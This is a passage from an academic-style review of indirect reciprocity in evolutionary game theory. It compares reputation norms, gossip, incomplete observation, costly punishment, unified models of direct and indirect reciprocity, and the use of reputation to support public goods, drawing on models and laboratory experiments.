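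With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, followers gain 1.994, unconditional helpers 1.992 and defectors 0.31. These payoffs are nearly the same as under Berger's tolerant scoring, and the remedy has the same weakness, since people who occasionally refuse to help do better than followers. Opinions are also still independent, so the theorem that no norm is strictly stable when opinions are independent still applies.

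Some evidence suggests that people forgive in this way. In the Zurich experiment, donors helped players with one refusal in their last five turns almost as often as players with none, but helped players with two much less often. If that is typical, people who refuse now and then would gain less than they do in the model.

### Judging the recipient too

When Ana refuses to help Ben, observers learn something about Ana, but they also learn that Ana probably thinks Ben is bad. None of the remedies so far uses this information about Ben. In *Indirect reciprocity with dual private assessment*, Tham and colleagues (2026) let observers revise their opinions of both people. One rule, recipient image scoring, proved especially effective. As Kobe University, where Tham works, describes it, observers consider a person good if they see someone help that person, and bad if they see someone refuse to.

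In the earlier case, Chidi mistakenly thinks Ben is bad while Ana and Ben think well of each other. Under Stern Judging alone, no act by any of the three could end the disagreement. With recipient image scoring, Chidi sees Ana help Ben and concludes that Ben is good. He may think worse of Ana for helping someone he had considered bad, but when he sees Ben help her, he thinks well of her again.

The effect is easy to calculate if everyone sees every act and judges donors by Stern Judging. Half of the changes in a person's reputation happen when they act as a donor, and disagreement then spreads as before. The other half happen when they are a recipient, and two observers then disagree only if exactly one of them makes an error. If *d* is the chance that two people disagree about a third and *e* is the chance that exactly one of them errs,

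*d* = ½[*d*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *d*)*e*] + ½*e*,

which gives *d* = 2*e*/(1 + 2*e*). With 5 percent errors, *e* is 9.5 percent and *d* is 16 percent, compared with 50 percent when observers judge only donors. About 78 percent of opinions are good. Followers gain 1.56, unconditional helpers 1.18 and defectors 0.82, so Stern Judging now keeps out both rivals. Occasional refusers also do worse than followers, because gains here change in a straight line with how often a person refuses.

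Tham and colleagues also used the supercomputer Fugaku to search more than a million combinations of norms. They found 61 that were evolutionarily stable and led to high cooperation, and under all of them observers updated the recipient's reputation in some form as well as the donor's. This is strong evidence that updating the recipient's reputation matters when people judge privately, at least among the norms in the search. Murase and Hilbe had noted that their theorem on independent opinions also covers norms that update both reputations. The theorem doesn't apply to recipient image scoring, because observers in effect copy the donor's opinion. Their opinions are therefore no longer independent, and spread much as they would through gossip, but without anyone talking.

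Murase and Hilbe (2023), in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*, characterized all the stable cooperative norms in a model with public assessment where recipients' reputations can change as well as donors'. Glaubitz and Fu (2024), in *The Other Side of the Coin*, then varied how often observers update the recipient's reputation instead of the donor's. They compared forgiving norms, under which a bad person becomes good again when a good person refuses to help them, with unforgiving norms, under which that person stays bad.

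Forgiving norms treat being refused help as a punishment that restores a bad person's good reputation. They produce more cooperation than unforgiving norms because people who lost their reputation by mistake recover it sooner, but they also let defectors recover without helping anyone. If half of all updates concern recipients, forgiving norms are stable only when the benefit of help is more than twice its cost, while unforgiving norms are stable at almost any benefit above the cost. Recipient image scoring is harsher than the unforgiving norms, since even a good person becomes bad when someone refuses to help them.

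Judging people by how others treat them can also perpetuate mistakes. If a donor wrongly refuses to help Ben, onlookers think he is bad, so the next donor refuses him too, and onlookers take this as confirmation. Ben can repair his reputation by helping someone, but a person who is poor or ill may seldom have the chance. Tham warns that the same tendency could contribute to exclusion and bullying if people treat someone badly only because they see others doing so.

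Nobody has yet tested whether people form reputations in this way, and Tham leaves the question to future research. Some evidence points the other way. Glaubitz and Fu cite a "virtuous victims" effect, in which people think better of crime victims. But refusing to help is not a crime, and onlookers may react differently when the person doing the harm has a good reputation. An experiment could show participants a well-regarded donor either helping or refusing to help the same person, then ask what they think of that person.

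### Which remedies need communication?

The next table compares the remedies under Stern Judging, with a benefit of 3, a cost of 1 and an error rate of 5 percent. It leaves out finer scores and generosity because neither made Stern Judging work in the simulations.

| Remedy | Must people communicate? | Discriminator | Lone unconditional helper | Lone defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
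| 100 rounds of gossip in a town of 100 | yes | 1.76 | 1.53 | 0.47 |
| Shared source that everyone consults | yes | 1.90 | 1.72 | 0.29 |
| Always taking the donor's point of view | in practice, yes | 1.90 | 1.72 | 0.29 |
| Look twice, forgive once | no | 1.99 | 1.99 | 0.31 |
| Recipient image scoring, everyone watching | no | 1.56 | 1.18 | 0.82 |

When people don't talk to each other, looking twice brings the most cooperation, but it gives followers almost no advantage over people who help everyone. Recipient image scoring brings less cooperation but protects it better. A shared source brings a lot of cooperation and protects it well, provided that people trust it and it makes no more mistakes than they would.

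Tham and colleagues suggest that several mechanisms for bringing opinions into line may have evolved together, each removing some of the disagreement. Gossip could spread the news of an act that only a few people saw, and onlookers could correct a false rumour by watching how others treat its target.

The remedies that need no communication work only if people can observe one another. To base each opinion on two acts, Chidi must have seen everyone he judges act twice, and to judge recipients, he must see how others treat them. If he has never seen Ana give or receive help, he can learn about her only from gossip or a shared source.

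## What if many acts go unseen?

Most acts have few witnesses, which may weaken people's reason to help. If the town learns of only one act in four, a donor who helps has only a quarter of the chance of getting credit that they would have if every act were known. Whether this makes cooperation harder depends on whether people keep their earlier opinion of someone whose latest act nobody saw, or regard that person as unknown.

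### Keeping the old reputation

Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, compared the two cases under public assessment. If people keep their earlier opinion, unseen acts don't affect whether cooperation is stable.

In the usual example, a good reputation brings one benefit of 3, because it lasts until the next turn as donor. If the town sees one act in four, a reputation lasts four turns on average and is worth 12. But helping is also seen only a quarter of the time, so its expected return is still 3. A defector is caught less often but keeps a bad reputation for longer, until the town sees them help. Lee and colleagues found much the same in their continuous model, where missing information mainly changed how quickly reputations settled.

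This works only if people stay long enough for their reputations to affect how others treat them. Suppose that people take an average of ten turns as donor before leaving town, that the townspeople see one act in twenty, and that 5 percent of judgments are wrong. A donor who gives up 1 to help then gets back 0.93 on average, so helping leaves the donor worse off. The result also assumes that everyone shares one opinion. When people judge privately, their opinions differ more if they have fewer observations in common, and that can undo cooperation.

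### Treating people as unknown

Cooperation does become harder if people forget, or refuse to rely on old news. Nowak and Sigmund showed that if donors know a recipient's reputation with probability *q* and otherwise help, *q* must be above *c*/*b*. Errors of judgment raise this requirement, so helping pays only if

*q*(1 − 2μ)*b* > *c*.

If a helper gives up 1 unit to provide someone else with 3, and the error rate is 5 percent, helping brings back 1.35 units when townspeople know half of all reputations. When they know only 30 percent, it brings back 0.81, which is less than the helper gave up.

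In Nowak and Sigmund's model, only donors lacked information. In *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, Nakamura and Masuda (2011) let observers lack it too, and checked all 512 combinations of 64 assessment rules and eight action rules. Every combination that kept cooperation stable had the same action rule, under which donors help people with good or unknown reputations and refuse those with bad ones.

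The assessment rules differed in how they judged someone who refuses to help an unknown person. Suppose Chidi knows that Ana is bad and refuses her, but the observer has never heard of Ana. A suspicious observer wrongly thinks Chidi is a defector. This can allow unconditional helpers to spread, because they never refuse anyone and so are never misjudged in this way. Under the suspicious version of Simple Standing, this happens if the town knows half of all reputations and the benefit of help is more than four times its cost.

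A trustful observer gives Chidi the benefit of the doubt, but also gives it to real defectors. Refusing to help then harms a defector only if the observer knew the recipient's reputation and a later donor knows the defector's. The probability of both is *q*². With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, *q* must be above 58 percent for cooperation to be stable, compared with 33 percent under suspicious norms. Nakamura and Masuda found that trustful norms, where stable, tend to bring more cooperation than suspicious ones.

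### Who pays for the information?

Someone has to watch what people do, remember it and pass it on. Once the information is shared, everyone can use it, so each person does best by leaving the work to others.

Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016), in *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment*, modelled a shared system for assessing reputations, with two kinds of discriminator. One pays a fee *k* towards the system, and the other uses it without paying. Both help the same people and earn the same reputation, so those who don't pay are always better off by *k*, however small it is. The payers die out, the system collapses, and discriminators can no longer tell whom to help.

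Sasaki and colleagues propose making payment part of a person's reputation. Discriminators refuse anyone who has not paid, even someone who has otherwise behaved well. Evaders then get no help, and paying is stable as long as the fee is smaller than what a payer gains from cooperation. In the usual example, if donors fail to give intended help 1 percent of the time, the fee for one turn as donor and one as recipient can be as high as 1.96, nearly the whole gain. There must still be enough payers at the start. With a benefit of 1.5, a cost of 1 and a fee of 0.3, payers took over from about 62 percent of possible starting mixtures.

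The free-rider problem also returns in a milder form, because someone could pay the fee but not bother to refuse help to evaders. Such people can spread by chance, although Sasaki and colleagues report preliminary results in which errors in the payment stage hold them back. Nakamura and Dieckmann (2016), in *Voting by Hands Promotes Institutionalised Monitoring in Indirect Reciprocity*, propose leaving the work to monitors who collect information and live on fees.

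Passing on information can be a sacrifice too. In the experiments in *Information exchange in laboratory markets*, participants could tell others about people they had dealt with, but they did so less often when it cost them more or when they were competing with one another. So models of gossip that let people exchange thousands of opinions for free are probably too optimistic.

Even free information takes effort to use. In the earlier example with 5 percent errors, discriminators gain only 0.05 more than unconditional helpers under Simple Standing, and 0.18 more under Stern Judging. If the effort of tracking reputations outweighs that gain, a person does better by helping everyone.

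### When refusing help is not enough

If reputations are too unreliable for refusing help to deter defectors, people could try punishing them. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2009), in *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment*, gave donors a third option, to pay a cost α to make the recipient lose β. They checked all 64 second-order assessment rules with nine action rules, again under public assessment. Only two action rules could keep cooperation stable. Both help good people, but one refuses to help bad people and the other punishes them.

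Punishment makes a bad reputation worse by β, so people have more reason to avoid one. Refusal alone keeps cooperation stable if 1 − 2μ is greater than *c*/*b*. With punishment, 1 − 2μ only has to be greater than *c*/(*b* + β) and α/(*b* + β). In Ohtsuki and colleagues' example, the benefit is 2, the cost is 1, and punishers pay 0.5 to take away 2. Cooperation survives error rates up to 37.5 percent with punishment, but only up to 25 percent without it.

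The difficulty is what this does to people's payoffs. The table gives the average gain over one turn as donor and one as recipient.

| Judgments that are wrong | Bad people are refused | Bad people are punished | Nobody ever helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 27% | not stable | 0.06 | 0 |
| 35% | not stable | −0.23 | 0 |

Refusing to help is better than punishment whenever it works. When it fails, punishment is better than no cooperation only if between 25 and about 29 percent of judgments are wrong. Above that, people would be better off if nobody helped anyone. If punishment takes away 2.5 instead of 2, it is never worthwhile.

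Everyone in this model follows the same norm, so people have bad reputations only because of mistakes, and all the punishment falls on people who did nothing wrong. Ohtsuki and colleagues also simulated two groups, one that refused to help people with bad reputations and one that punished them. Members could move to whichever group was doing better, and the group that didn't punish soon won.

### Which mistakes make punishment worthwhile

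Ohtsuki and colleagues assumed that judgments are equally likely to go wrong in either direction. Murase (2024), in *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability*, added a one-sided mistake, in which observers sometimes take a refusal for help but never take help for a refusal. This is plausible because defectors try to hide their refusals, while people who help want others to know.

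The next table compares two towns with the same benefit, cost and punishment as before. In the first, 30 percent of judgments are wrong. In the second, only 1 percent are wrong, but observers mistake 59 percent of refusals for help.

| | 30% of judgments wrong | 59% of refusals pass for help |
|---|---|---|
| Return on helping a good person, if bad people are refused | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Return on helping a good person, if bad people are punished | 1.6 | 1.6 |
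| People with good reputations under punishment | 70% | 99% |
| Average gain under punishment | −0.05 | 0.97 |

A helper gives up 1, so in both towns the threat of refusal is too weak to sustain cooperation, but the threat of punishment is strong enough. The first town constantly punishes innocent people, while the second hardly punishes anyone. Nobody in the second town has a reason to refuse a good person, so observers have few refusals to miss. Punishment there is unlikely, but it is severe enough to deter people from refusing.

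Kim and Murase found that punishment also works when reputations are unknown, provided that people help strangers and punish only those they know to be bad. They compare this to the legal principle of "innocent until proven guilty". With a benefit of 3 and the same punishment, cooperation is stable if people know more than a fifth of reputations, compared with more than a third without punishment. Punishment is not worthwhile, however, when donors often fail to give the help they intended, because it again falls on people who meant well.

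These results hold only if honest people are rarely suspected. In a town where people hide their refusals, neighbours may also start to suspect those who have nothing to hide, and then the first column of the table applies. Murase suggests that a society could deliberately adopt the one-sided rule by treating doubtful cases as good.

Punishment can also be worthwhile when a town contains real defectors. Ohtsuki and colleagues did not study mixtures of strategies. *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2026) models people who pass on help they have received, and otherwise help good people and punish bad ones. If help gives the recipient 3 and takes 1 from the helper, then without punishment these people settle at half the population, and defectors make up the other half. Punishment increases their share, and if punishers lose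 little enough relative to the harm they do, it also raises everyone's average payoff.

In this model, the remaining defectors protect cooperation. Unconditional helpers can't spread, because they get a bad reputation for helping defectors and are punished. A small cost of keeping track of reputations doesn't destabilize the mixture, though it does destabilize a strategy that combines only reputation and punishment. But Sasaki and Uchida left out errors of judgment, which made punishment so wasteful in the 2009 model.

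### Punishing strangers in the laboratory

Ule, Schram and colleagues (2009), in *Indirect Punishment and Generosity towards Strangers*, tested how people behave when they can help, refuse or punish. The 140 participants played 100 rounds in groups of ten, with random pairs. A donor could give up 200 points so that the recipient got 250, give up 50 to "hurt" the recipient, or do nothing. In eight groups, hurting took 250 points from the recipient. In the other six, it took nothing and was only a gesture. Donors saw the recipient's last three decisions.

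Participants helped about equally often in both versions, 61 and 60 percent of the time. They seldom punished anyone, doing so 3.4 percent of the time in the version where punishment did harm and 1.1 percent in the version where it didn't. Yet this small amount of punishment changed which strategies did best. The table shows average points per round.

| Strategy | Hurting does no harm | Hurting does harm |
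|---|---|---|
| Never helps | 23.69 | 6.16 |
| Helps only when own record is poor | 17.55 | 14.23 |
| Rewards good records | 14.27 | 14.80 |
| Rewards good records, considering context | 11.29 | 13.80 |
| Always helps | 4.79 | 7.51 |
| Punishes bad records | none | −5.39 |
| Punishes bad records, considering context | none | 6.36 |

Donors hurt persistent defectors 12.8 percent of the time. Because a player is the recipient in half of the rounds, these defectors lose 16 points a round on average from being hurt, nearly all of the difference between the two columns. When hurting did harm, players who rewarded others earned more than the two kinds of defectors taken together, though a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 15.

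The parameters favoured punishment. The benefit of help was only 1.25 times the cost, so by Ohtsuki and colleagues' formula, refusal alone would keep cooperation stable only if fewer than 10 percent of judgments were wrong. Punishment also did little against people who helped only to maintain their own record, the kind of player who did well in Zurich, and these people earned almost as much as those who rewarded others.

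The punishers did badly. There were only about ten of them, and everyone else benefited from their efforts. If people copied those who earned more, the punishers would disappear and defectors would regain their advantage. It may help that people punish less when they can also use reputation. Milinski describes an experiment combining the two in which punishment became much rarer, fell mainly on the worst free-riders, and remained popular when participants had a choice. Punishers would also be better off if others thought well of them for punishing.

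### Do punishers gain a good reputation?

Models with punishment generally assume that punishing a bad person earns a better reputation than refusing to help them. Under the norms that Ohtsuki and colleagues found to be stable, those who punish a bad person become good and those who merely refuse become bad. The gain needn't be large. In their example, punishing lowers the punisher's payoff by 0.5 and a good reputation is worth 4, so punishing is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a good reputation by more than 12.5 percentage points compared with refusing.

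Experiments give mixed evidence on whether punishing others improves a person's reputation. *Third-Party Punishment or Compensation?* reviews work by Barclay in which people rated punishers as more trustworthy, more concerned for the group and more worthy of respect than those who did not intervene, but also as less nice. Punishing someone who had cooperated led to a bad reputation. Compensating someone led to a good reputation, whether or not that person was a victim, so generosity is the safer way to impress people. *Both Loved and Feared* found that people see punishers as both formidable and likeable, but that only dominant individuals may get these benefits.

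In the experiment reported in *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, participants spent more on both punishing and helping when someone was watching, but the increase was larger for helping. Observers also preferred helpers as partners more strongly than they preferred punishers. Punishment seems to be an ambiguous sign of good character, perhaps because people punish out of spite as well as fairness.

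In *Coevolution of Third-Party Punishment and Punishment Reputation Dependency*, Ozaki and Ihara (2025) asked how people could have come to value punishers. They simulated 100 players who judged one another by Image Scoring, and let both punishing and the habit of crediting punishers evolve. Together, the two traits made it much easier for cooperation to start. At that stage people differ widely in how willing they are to help, and those who punish tend to be more helpful, so others benefit from trusting them.

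Once nearly everyone helps, punishing others reveals little about a person, and most punishment falls on people who mistakenly failed to help. Punishment then did not make cooperation last longer, and may have hastened its collapse. This may be partly due to Image Scoring, which already spreads the damage from mistakes. Ozaki and Ihara note that other norms could give different results.

The evidence on ratings also lacks the comparison that matters most for the models, between punishing a defector and refusing to help them. Barclay's participants compared punishers with people who did nothing. In a helping game, however, a donor can refuse to help a defector at no cost, and most of Ule's participants preferred this to punishing. An experiment could show people one donor who refuses to help a known defector and another who pays to hurt one, then test which donor they are more willing to help.

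## What if personal experience contradicts someone's reputation?

Suppose Ana is widely admired for her generosity, but she never helps Chidi, who works at the next desk. When she asks him for help, he should refuse if he goes by his own experience but agree if he goes by her reputation. For a long time theorists could say little about this case, because their models gave people only one of the two kinds of information.

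### Why theorists studied the two kinds apart

Direct reciprocity takes little memory, since a Tit for Tat player has to remember only one act for each person he deals with. Indirect reciprocity takes more, because someone has to know how Ana treated others and, under most of the successful norms, those people's reputations. *The Evolution of a Unified Framework of Reciprocity*, an account by one of the researchers who first combined the two, gives this difference in complexity as a reason the question was hard to answer.

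The two literatures had also come to differ in smaller ways. Theorists of direct reciprocity mostly studied the prisoner's dilemma in general, while theorists of indirect reciprocity mostly studied the donation game, a special case of it. Generous versions of Tit for Tat work well despite misunderstandings, but the leading eight strategies of indirect reciprocity do not when people judge each other privately.

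### One model for both kinds

*A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) combines both in a single model. Random pairs from a population of *n* people meet, and each member decides whether to help the other. Each person privately considers everyone else good or bad, helps those they consider good, and revises these opinions after seeing someone help or refuse.

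People differ in their receptivity, the chance that they revise their opinion of Ana after watching her deal with a third person. At 0 they judge her only by how she treated them, which is direct reciprocity. At 1 they count everything she does equally, which is indirect reciprocity. Even low receptivity can let what people observe override their own experience. In a town of 50, if Chidi revises his opinion after only one in ten of Ana's dealings with others, there is an 83 percent chance that he will have replaced the opinion he formed at their last meeting by the time they meet again.

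Direct and indirect reciprocity can both sustain cooperation through the same sort of rule, which is to always help people who helped and to forgive a refusal with some fixed probability. The direct version is Generous Tit for Tat, and the indirect version is generous scoring. Once everyone follows either rule, nobody gains or loses by switching to another, however much information they use.

The two versions need different conditions. Let *w* again be the chance that the same two people meet again, and μ the chance that a bystander mistakes help for refusal or the reverse. Direct reciprocity needs *w* > *c*/*b*, and indirect reciprocity needs

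*w* > *c*/{*b* + (*n* − 2)[(1 − 2μ)*b* − *c*]}.

The table gives the smallest workable *w* in a town of 50, with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1.

| Share of bystanders' observations that are wrong | Direct reciprocity | Indirect reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33% | 1% |
| 20% | 33% | 2% |
| 30% | 33% | 8% |
| 35% | 33% | impossible |

This assumes that people never misread their own interactions. When Schmid and colleagues gave direct and indirect observations the same error rate, indirect reciprocity worked wherever direct reciprocity did. They also proved that weighing the two sources adds nothing in this case, because if an intermediate receptivity can sustain cooperation, so can a receptivity of 0 or 1.

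Direct reciprocity often has the advantage in getting cooperation started. Suppose some people in a large town reciprocate but forgive one refusal in five, and the rest never help anyone. The next table shows how common the reciprocators must be to earn more than the defectors when errors are rare.

| Chance of meeting again | Direct reciprocators needed | Indirect reciprocators needed |
|---|---|---|
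| 40% | never enough | 42% |
| 50% | 75% | 42% |
| 90% | 19% | 42% |
| nearly 100% | 13% | 42% |

In simulations, people who could choose between direct and indirect reciprocity relied on their own experience when they met often or when outside information was poor. They relied on third-party information when it was accurate and they met only occasionally. Indirect reciprocity helps when people seldom meet because news of a defector travels quickly. But reciprocators who refuse to help defectors also look bad to other reciprocators, so they do well only once they are common. Indirect reciprocity also suffered more than direct reciprocity when people often tried out strategies at random.

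On this account, Chidi should trust his own experience of a colleague he sees every day. But the model doesn't quite capture his predicament. In the model, he holds one opinion of Ana at a time, and the latest event he takes into account replaces it, so he never has to weigh a good reputation against bad treatment.

He might also pay help forward, letting how Ana treated him affect how he treats Ben. Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024), in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*, added this third source. It mostly harmed cooperation when new strategies were rare. People who paid help forward could replace direct reciprocators by chance, since both kinds helped nearly all the time, and defectors then took over. When people tried a random strategy about one time in ten, direct reciprocity persisted and cooperation was high.

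### Beyond the donation game

In the donation game, a helper gives up the same amount whatever the other person does. *Stable strategies of direct and indirect reciprocity across all social dilemmas* (Hübner, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) examines games where that amount depends on what the other person does. In these games, with more than two people and any errors at all, no rule that takes third parties into account but looks only at a person's own last act can be stable, unless it treats everyone alike regardless of how they acted. Someone who deviates from such a rule by tracking how various pairs have treated one another can always do better.

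The solution is to consider what both people did in the last encounter. Chidi would ask what Ana did and what the other person did to her. Hübner and colleagues prove that people can sustain full cooperation in every two-person dilemma if they meet again often enough and make few enough errors. They can do this with such rules or, in the easiest games, by simply cooperating. This holds for direct reciprocity, indirect reciprocity and any mixture of the two.

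How often people need to meet again depends on the game. In the earlier example, cooperating with a defector is especially damaging, with a gain *g* of 0.5 and a loss *l* of 2.5. Without errors, direct reciprocity then needs a 71 percent chance of meeting again, compared with 33 percent in the donation game, and indirect reciprocity in a town of 50 needs 5 percent instead of 1 percent. Once everyone follows one of these rules, a lone deviant earns the same whatever they do, so the rules are no better protected against drift than generous scoring.

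### Friends and strangers

In both of these models, everyone meets everyone else equally often. *A model of local and global reciprocity* (Kawakatsu, Murase and colleagues, 2026) instead divides a very large population into small neighbourhoods. Each person plays a share λ of their games with neighbours, whose behaviour they see for themselves, and the rest with strangers, whom they know only by public reputation.

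In the researchers' model, people play Tit for Tat with neighbours, helping if the neighbour's last act within the neighbourhood was to help, whoever received it. They act as discriminators with strangers. The public judges everyone by Image Scoring, counting acts towards both neighbours and strangers. Intended help sometimes fails, but nobody helps by accident.

Under Image Scoring, unconditional helpers normally displace discriminators, but games between neighbours can change this. Suppose an unconditional helper joins a discriminator in a neighbourhood of two. They help each other, so both gain good reputations and strangers help them both. The discriminator refuses to help most strangers, who have poor reputations, and so gives up less by helping. If enough games are between neighbours, the discriminator earns a higher payoff than the helper.

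A defector next door has the opposite effect. The two soon stop helping each other and neither earns anything at home, so the discriminator has to make up the difference among strangers. With μ as the chance of a wrong judgment and μₑ the chance that intended help fails, this works only if

λ < 1 − 1/[(*b*/*c*)(1 − 2μ)(1 − μₑ)].

With a benefit of 3, a cost of 1 and both kinds of error at 10 percent, discriminators keep out defectors if fewer than 54 percent of games are local, and keep out unconditional helpers if more than 42 percent are. Between those limits they resist both. For neighbourhoods of two, such a range exists at these error rates whenever the benefit is more than 1.39 times the cost. In a neighbourhood of three, keeping out the helpers would take about 60 percent local games, which is too many to keep out the defectors, so no share of local games keeps out both.

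The result is weaker than it sounds, because there is little cooperation to protect. After one failed attempt to help, neighbours begin refusing each other, and since nobody helps by accident, they never start helping each other again. The table gives average payoffs per round when half of all games are local.

| Newcomer | Newcomer's payoff | Neighbour's payoff | Everyone else's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
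| Always helps | 1.42 | 1.52 | 0.14 |
| Never helps | 0.135 | 0.141 | 0.141 |

If everyone helped whenever they could, each would earn 1.80. Discriminators earn 0.14 because they grant only about 7 percent of requests. An unconditional helper among them earns slightly less than their neighbour but ten times as much as everyone else. In the model, the helper still counts as beaten because people can imitate only their neighbours. Kawakatsu and colleagues describe this as a more stringent test than the usual one. It is more stringent when the challengers are defectors, who might wreck a single group of friends, but it seems to me more lenient when they are unconditional helpers, because their generosity enriches the neighbour they have to beat. The researchers acknowledge that a discriminator elsewhere in the population would gain by switching to always helping.

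The result also depends on the assumed rates of mistakes. If people accidentally help as often as they accidentally fail to help, the two limits coincide and no mix of local and global games keeps out both rivals.

### Overlooking the bad news

Tit for Tat ignores a neighbour's public reputation. The researchers also let people use both personal experience and reputation. This raises Chidi's question, because a neighbour may have behaved badly in local games and still have a good reputation. The table compares four rules for treating neighbours, in neighbourhoods of two where half of all games are local. People still judge strangers by reputation.

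| Help a neighbour if | Requests granted, 1.25% errors | Requests granted, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|
| their last local act was to help | 1% | 7% |
| their public reputation is good | 33% | 32% |
| both are true | 1% | 7% |
| either is true | 95% | 65% |

When personal experience and reputation conflict, the most cooperative rule is to ignore the unfavourable one. Someone who fails to help a stranger may lose their good reputation, but a neighbour they have helped will still help them. Someone who fails to help a neighbour usually has both their reputation and the neighbour's experience against them, but can end the quarrel by helping a stranger, which restores their reputation. Forgiving a neighbour's refusal usually matters more than forgiving a bad reputation, because a refusal between neighbours sets off the endless retaliation.

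When errors are rare and λ is suitable, this forgiving rule also keeps out both unconditional helpers and defectors. With a 20 percent error rate, it fails in neighbourhoods of two, because defectors get a good reputation by mistake often enough to exploit their neighbour. It still works in neighbourhoods of three, because the two forgiving neighbours keep helping each other.

The model's advice to forgive may not apply to Chidi and Ana. It assumes that everyone in the population means well, so a refusal nearly always results from some accident, which isn't true of Ana. The researchers tested the forgiving rule against people who always help and people who never do, but not against someone who helps every stranger and always refuses her neighbour.

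With a 1.25 percent error rate and 60 percent of games local, the forgiving rule resists both of the rivals they tried. Under their equations, a person like Ana would have a good reputation about 40 percent of the time and get her neighbour's help just as often, without helping in return. She would earn 0.78 a round and her neighbour 0.11, so by the model's own test she could spread. But people in other neighbourhoods earn 1.90, so her only advantage is over the neighbour she exploits.

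Even this assumes that her conduct at home counts towards her public reputation. If it stayed private, as it often does in an office, she would look good nearly all the time and Chidi would almost never refuse her. Kawakatsu and colleagues leave separate reputations for separate settings to future work. Their advice seems right to me for a colleague who has let him down once, but if she does it every week, Chidi has evidence that the public lacks, and Tit for Tat would at least stop him losing out.

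### What people do

Experiments suggest that people use both personal experience and reputation. Pal and colleagues conclude from the evidence that people often combine their own experience with that of others, and Schmid and colleagues note that people sometimes act on reputation even with a partner they have dealt with before. In a gossip experiment by Sommerfeld and colleagues, written comments swayed even students who could see for themselves what a person had done.

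But "combining" personal experience and reputation could mean helping only people who are good by both measures, or helping anyone who is good by either. In the table above, 1 percent of requests are granted under the first rule and 95 percent under the second. The average weight people give each source would not show which rule they use. To find out, experimenters have to look at how people treat a partner who has been kind to them but has a bad reputation, and one who, like Ana, has been unkind to them but has a good reputation.

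## Can reputation sustain cooperation across a large society?

People with bad reputations lose out because others refuse to help them. The threat of refusal works when one person needs a favour from another, but much of what a large society needs is a public good, a benefit that nobody can withhold from people who didn't contribute. If Ana and her neighbours clean up a river, Chidi gets clean water whether or not he joined in. Ana could stay at home next time to punish Chidi, but that would harm everyone who did the work as much as it harmed him.

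Reputation might still protect the river. People could do favours only for neighbours who joined in, or decide whether to join in by looking at who else will benefit. Theorists have modelled both.

### Favours for those who contribute

*Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2004) combines a group project with mutual aid. In its model, each of *n* people first decides whether to contribute *C* to a project that brings the other members a total benefit of *B*. Then, in each round of mutual aid, a random member falls into need, and each of the others can give up *c* to provide that member with *b*. After every round there is a chance *w* of another.

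People who follow a strategy called Shunner contribute to the project and then help anyone in good standing. Someone who doesn't contribute stays in bad standing for life. A contributor who fails to help someone in good standing also loses good standing, but can regain it by helping later. Despite the name, Shunners do not judge by the Shunning norm, because people keep their good standing when they refuse to help someone in bad standing.

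If everyone is a Shunner, a newcomer who neither contributes nor helps does worse than the rest when

[(*n* − 1)/*n*] × (*b* − *c*)(1 − *e*)(1 − *we*)/(1 − *w*) > *C*,

where *e* is the chance that intended help fails. The left side is what a member in good standing gains from mutual aid. In one of the researchers' examples, 100 people exchange favours for 20 rounds on average, each favour is worth 2 and takes 1 from the helper, and 5 percent of intended favours fail. Mutual aid is then worth 17.9 to each member, while the contribution takes only 5. The threat of losing aid would be strong enough even if the favours lasted only about six rounds.

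In most models with punishment, punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, so people who contribute but leave the punishing to others do better than those who punish. Theorists call this the second-order free-rider problem. It doesn't arise here, because Chidi saves *c* whenever he refuses to help a neighbour who did not contribute. Shunners therefore do slightly better than people who contribute and then help everybody, but each refusal lowers the group's total payoff, because the favour would have been worth more than *c* to the neighbour.

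The project's benefit, *B*, does not appear in the condition. A community can therefore use the threat to enforce any contribution smaller than members' gains from mutual aid, so reputation can sustain even a useless project.

Fowler (2005), in *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, objected that the model leaves out people who contribute to the project but then accept favours without returning them. In his simplified version, cooperation unravels once they appear. The objection is right if donors look only at who contributed. But under the original rule, these people lose their good standing the first time they refuse to help a neighbour who has it. In the example with 100 people, each would gain about 1.9 from mutual aid, almost all of it in the first round, instead of 17.9. The solution therefore requires donors to keep track of both contributions and favours.

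It is harder to explain how people would start linking mutual aid to a shared project. Suppose a few Shunners, who refuse to help anyone who has not contributed, arrive in a town that already exchanges favours but has no project. Their neighbours see no reason for these refusals, think badly of the Shunners and refuse them in turn. Panchanathan and Boyd calculated how much Shunners would have to cluster together to spread. If the project brings others 10 and each contribution takes 1 from the contributor, the chance that two members of a group share a strategy must exceed what random mixing would produce by about 8 percent when favours last two rounds, 25 percent when they last ten and 32 percent when they last a hundred. Long-lasting mutual aid therefore makes the arrangement harder to introduce, even though it also makes it stable. A few people who want their town to switch projects, for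 example from clearing a forest to preserving it, face the same difficulty. Panchanathan and Boyd suggest that competition between groups could solve it, since groups that link mutual aid to a project do better.

### Combining the two games in the laboratory

An experiment in Hamburg, published in 2002, tested whether people's favours depend on the recipient's contributions to a group project. The 114 first-year students played under pseudonyms in 19 groups of six. In the group project, each could put 2.50 marks into a pot, which the researchers doubled and divided equally among the six, so a contributor got back 83 pfennigs of their own 2.50 marks. In the helping game, a donor could give up 2.50 marks so that the recipient got 4. Everyone could see what the recipient had done in both games, and recipients could not later repay their donors directly.

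Ten groups alternated between the games for 16 rounds, and contributions to the project stayed high. The other nine groups played eight rounds of the project first, and their contributions fell steadily, as they usually do in such experiments. Cooperation recovered as soon as these groups moved on to the helping game. In the groups that alternated, students who had just refused to contribute were more likely to be refused help in the next round.

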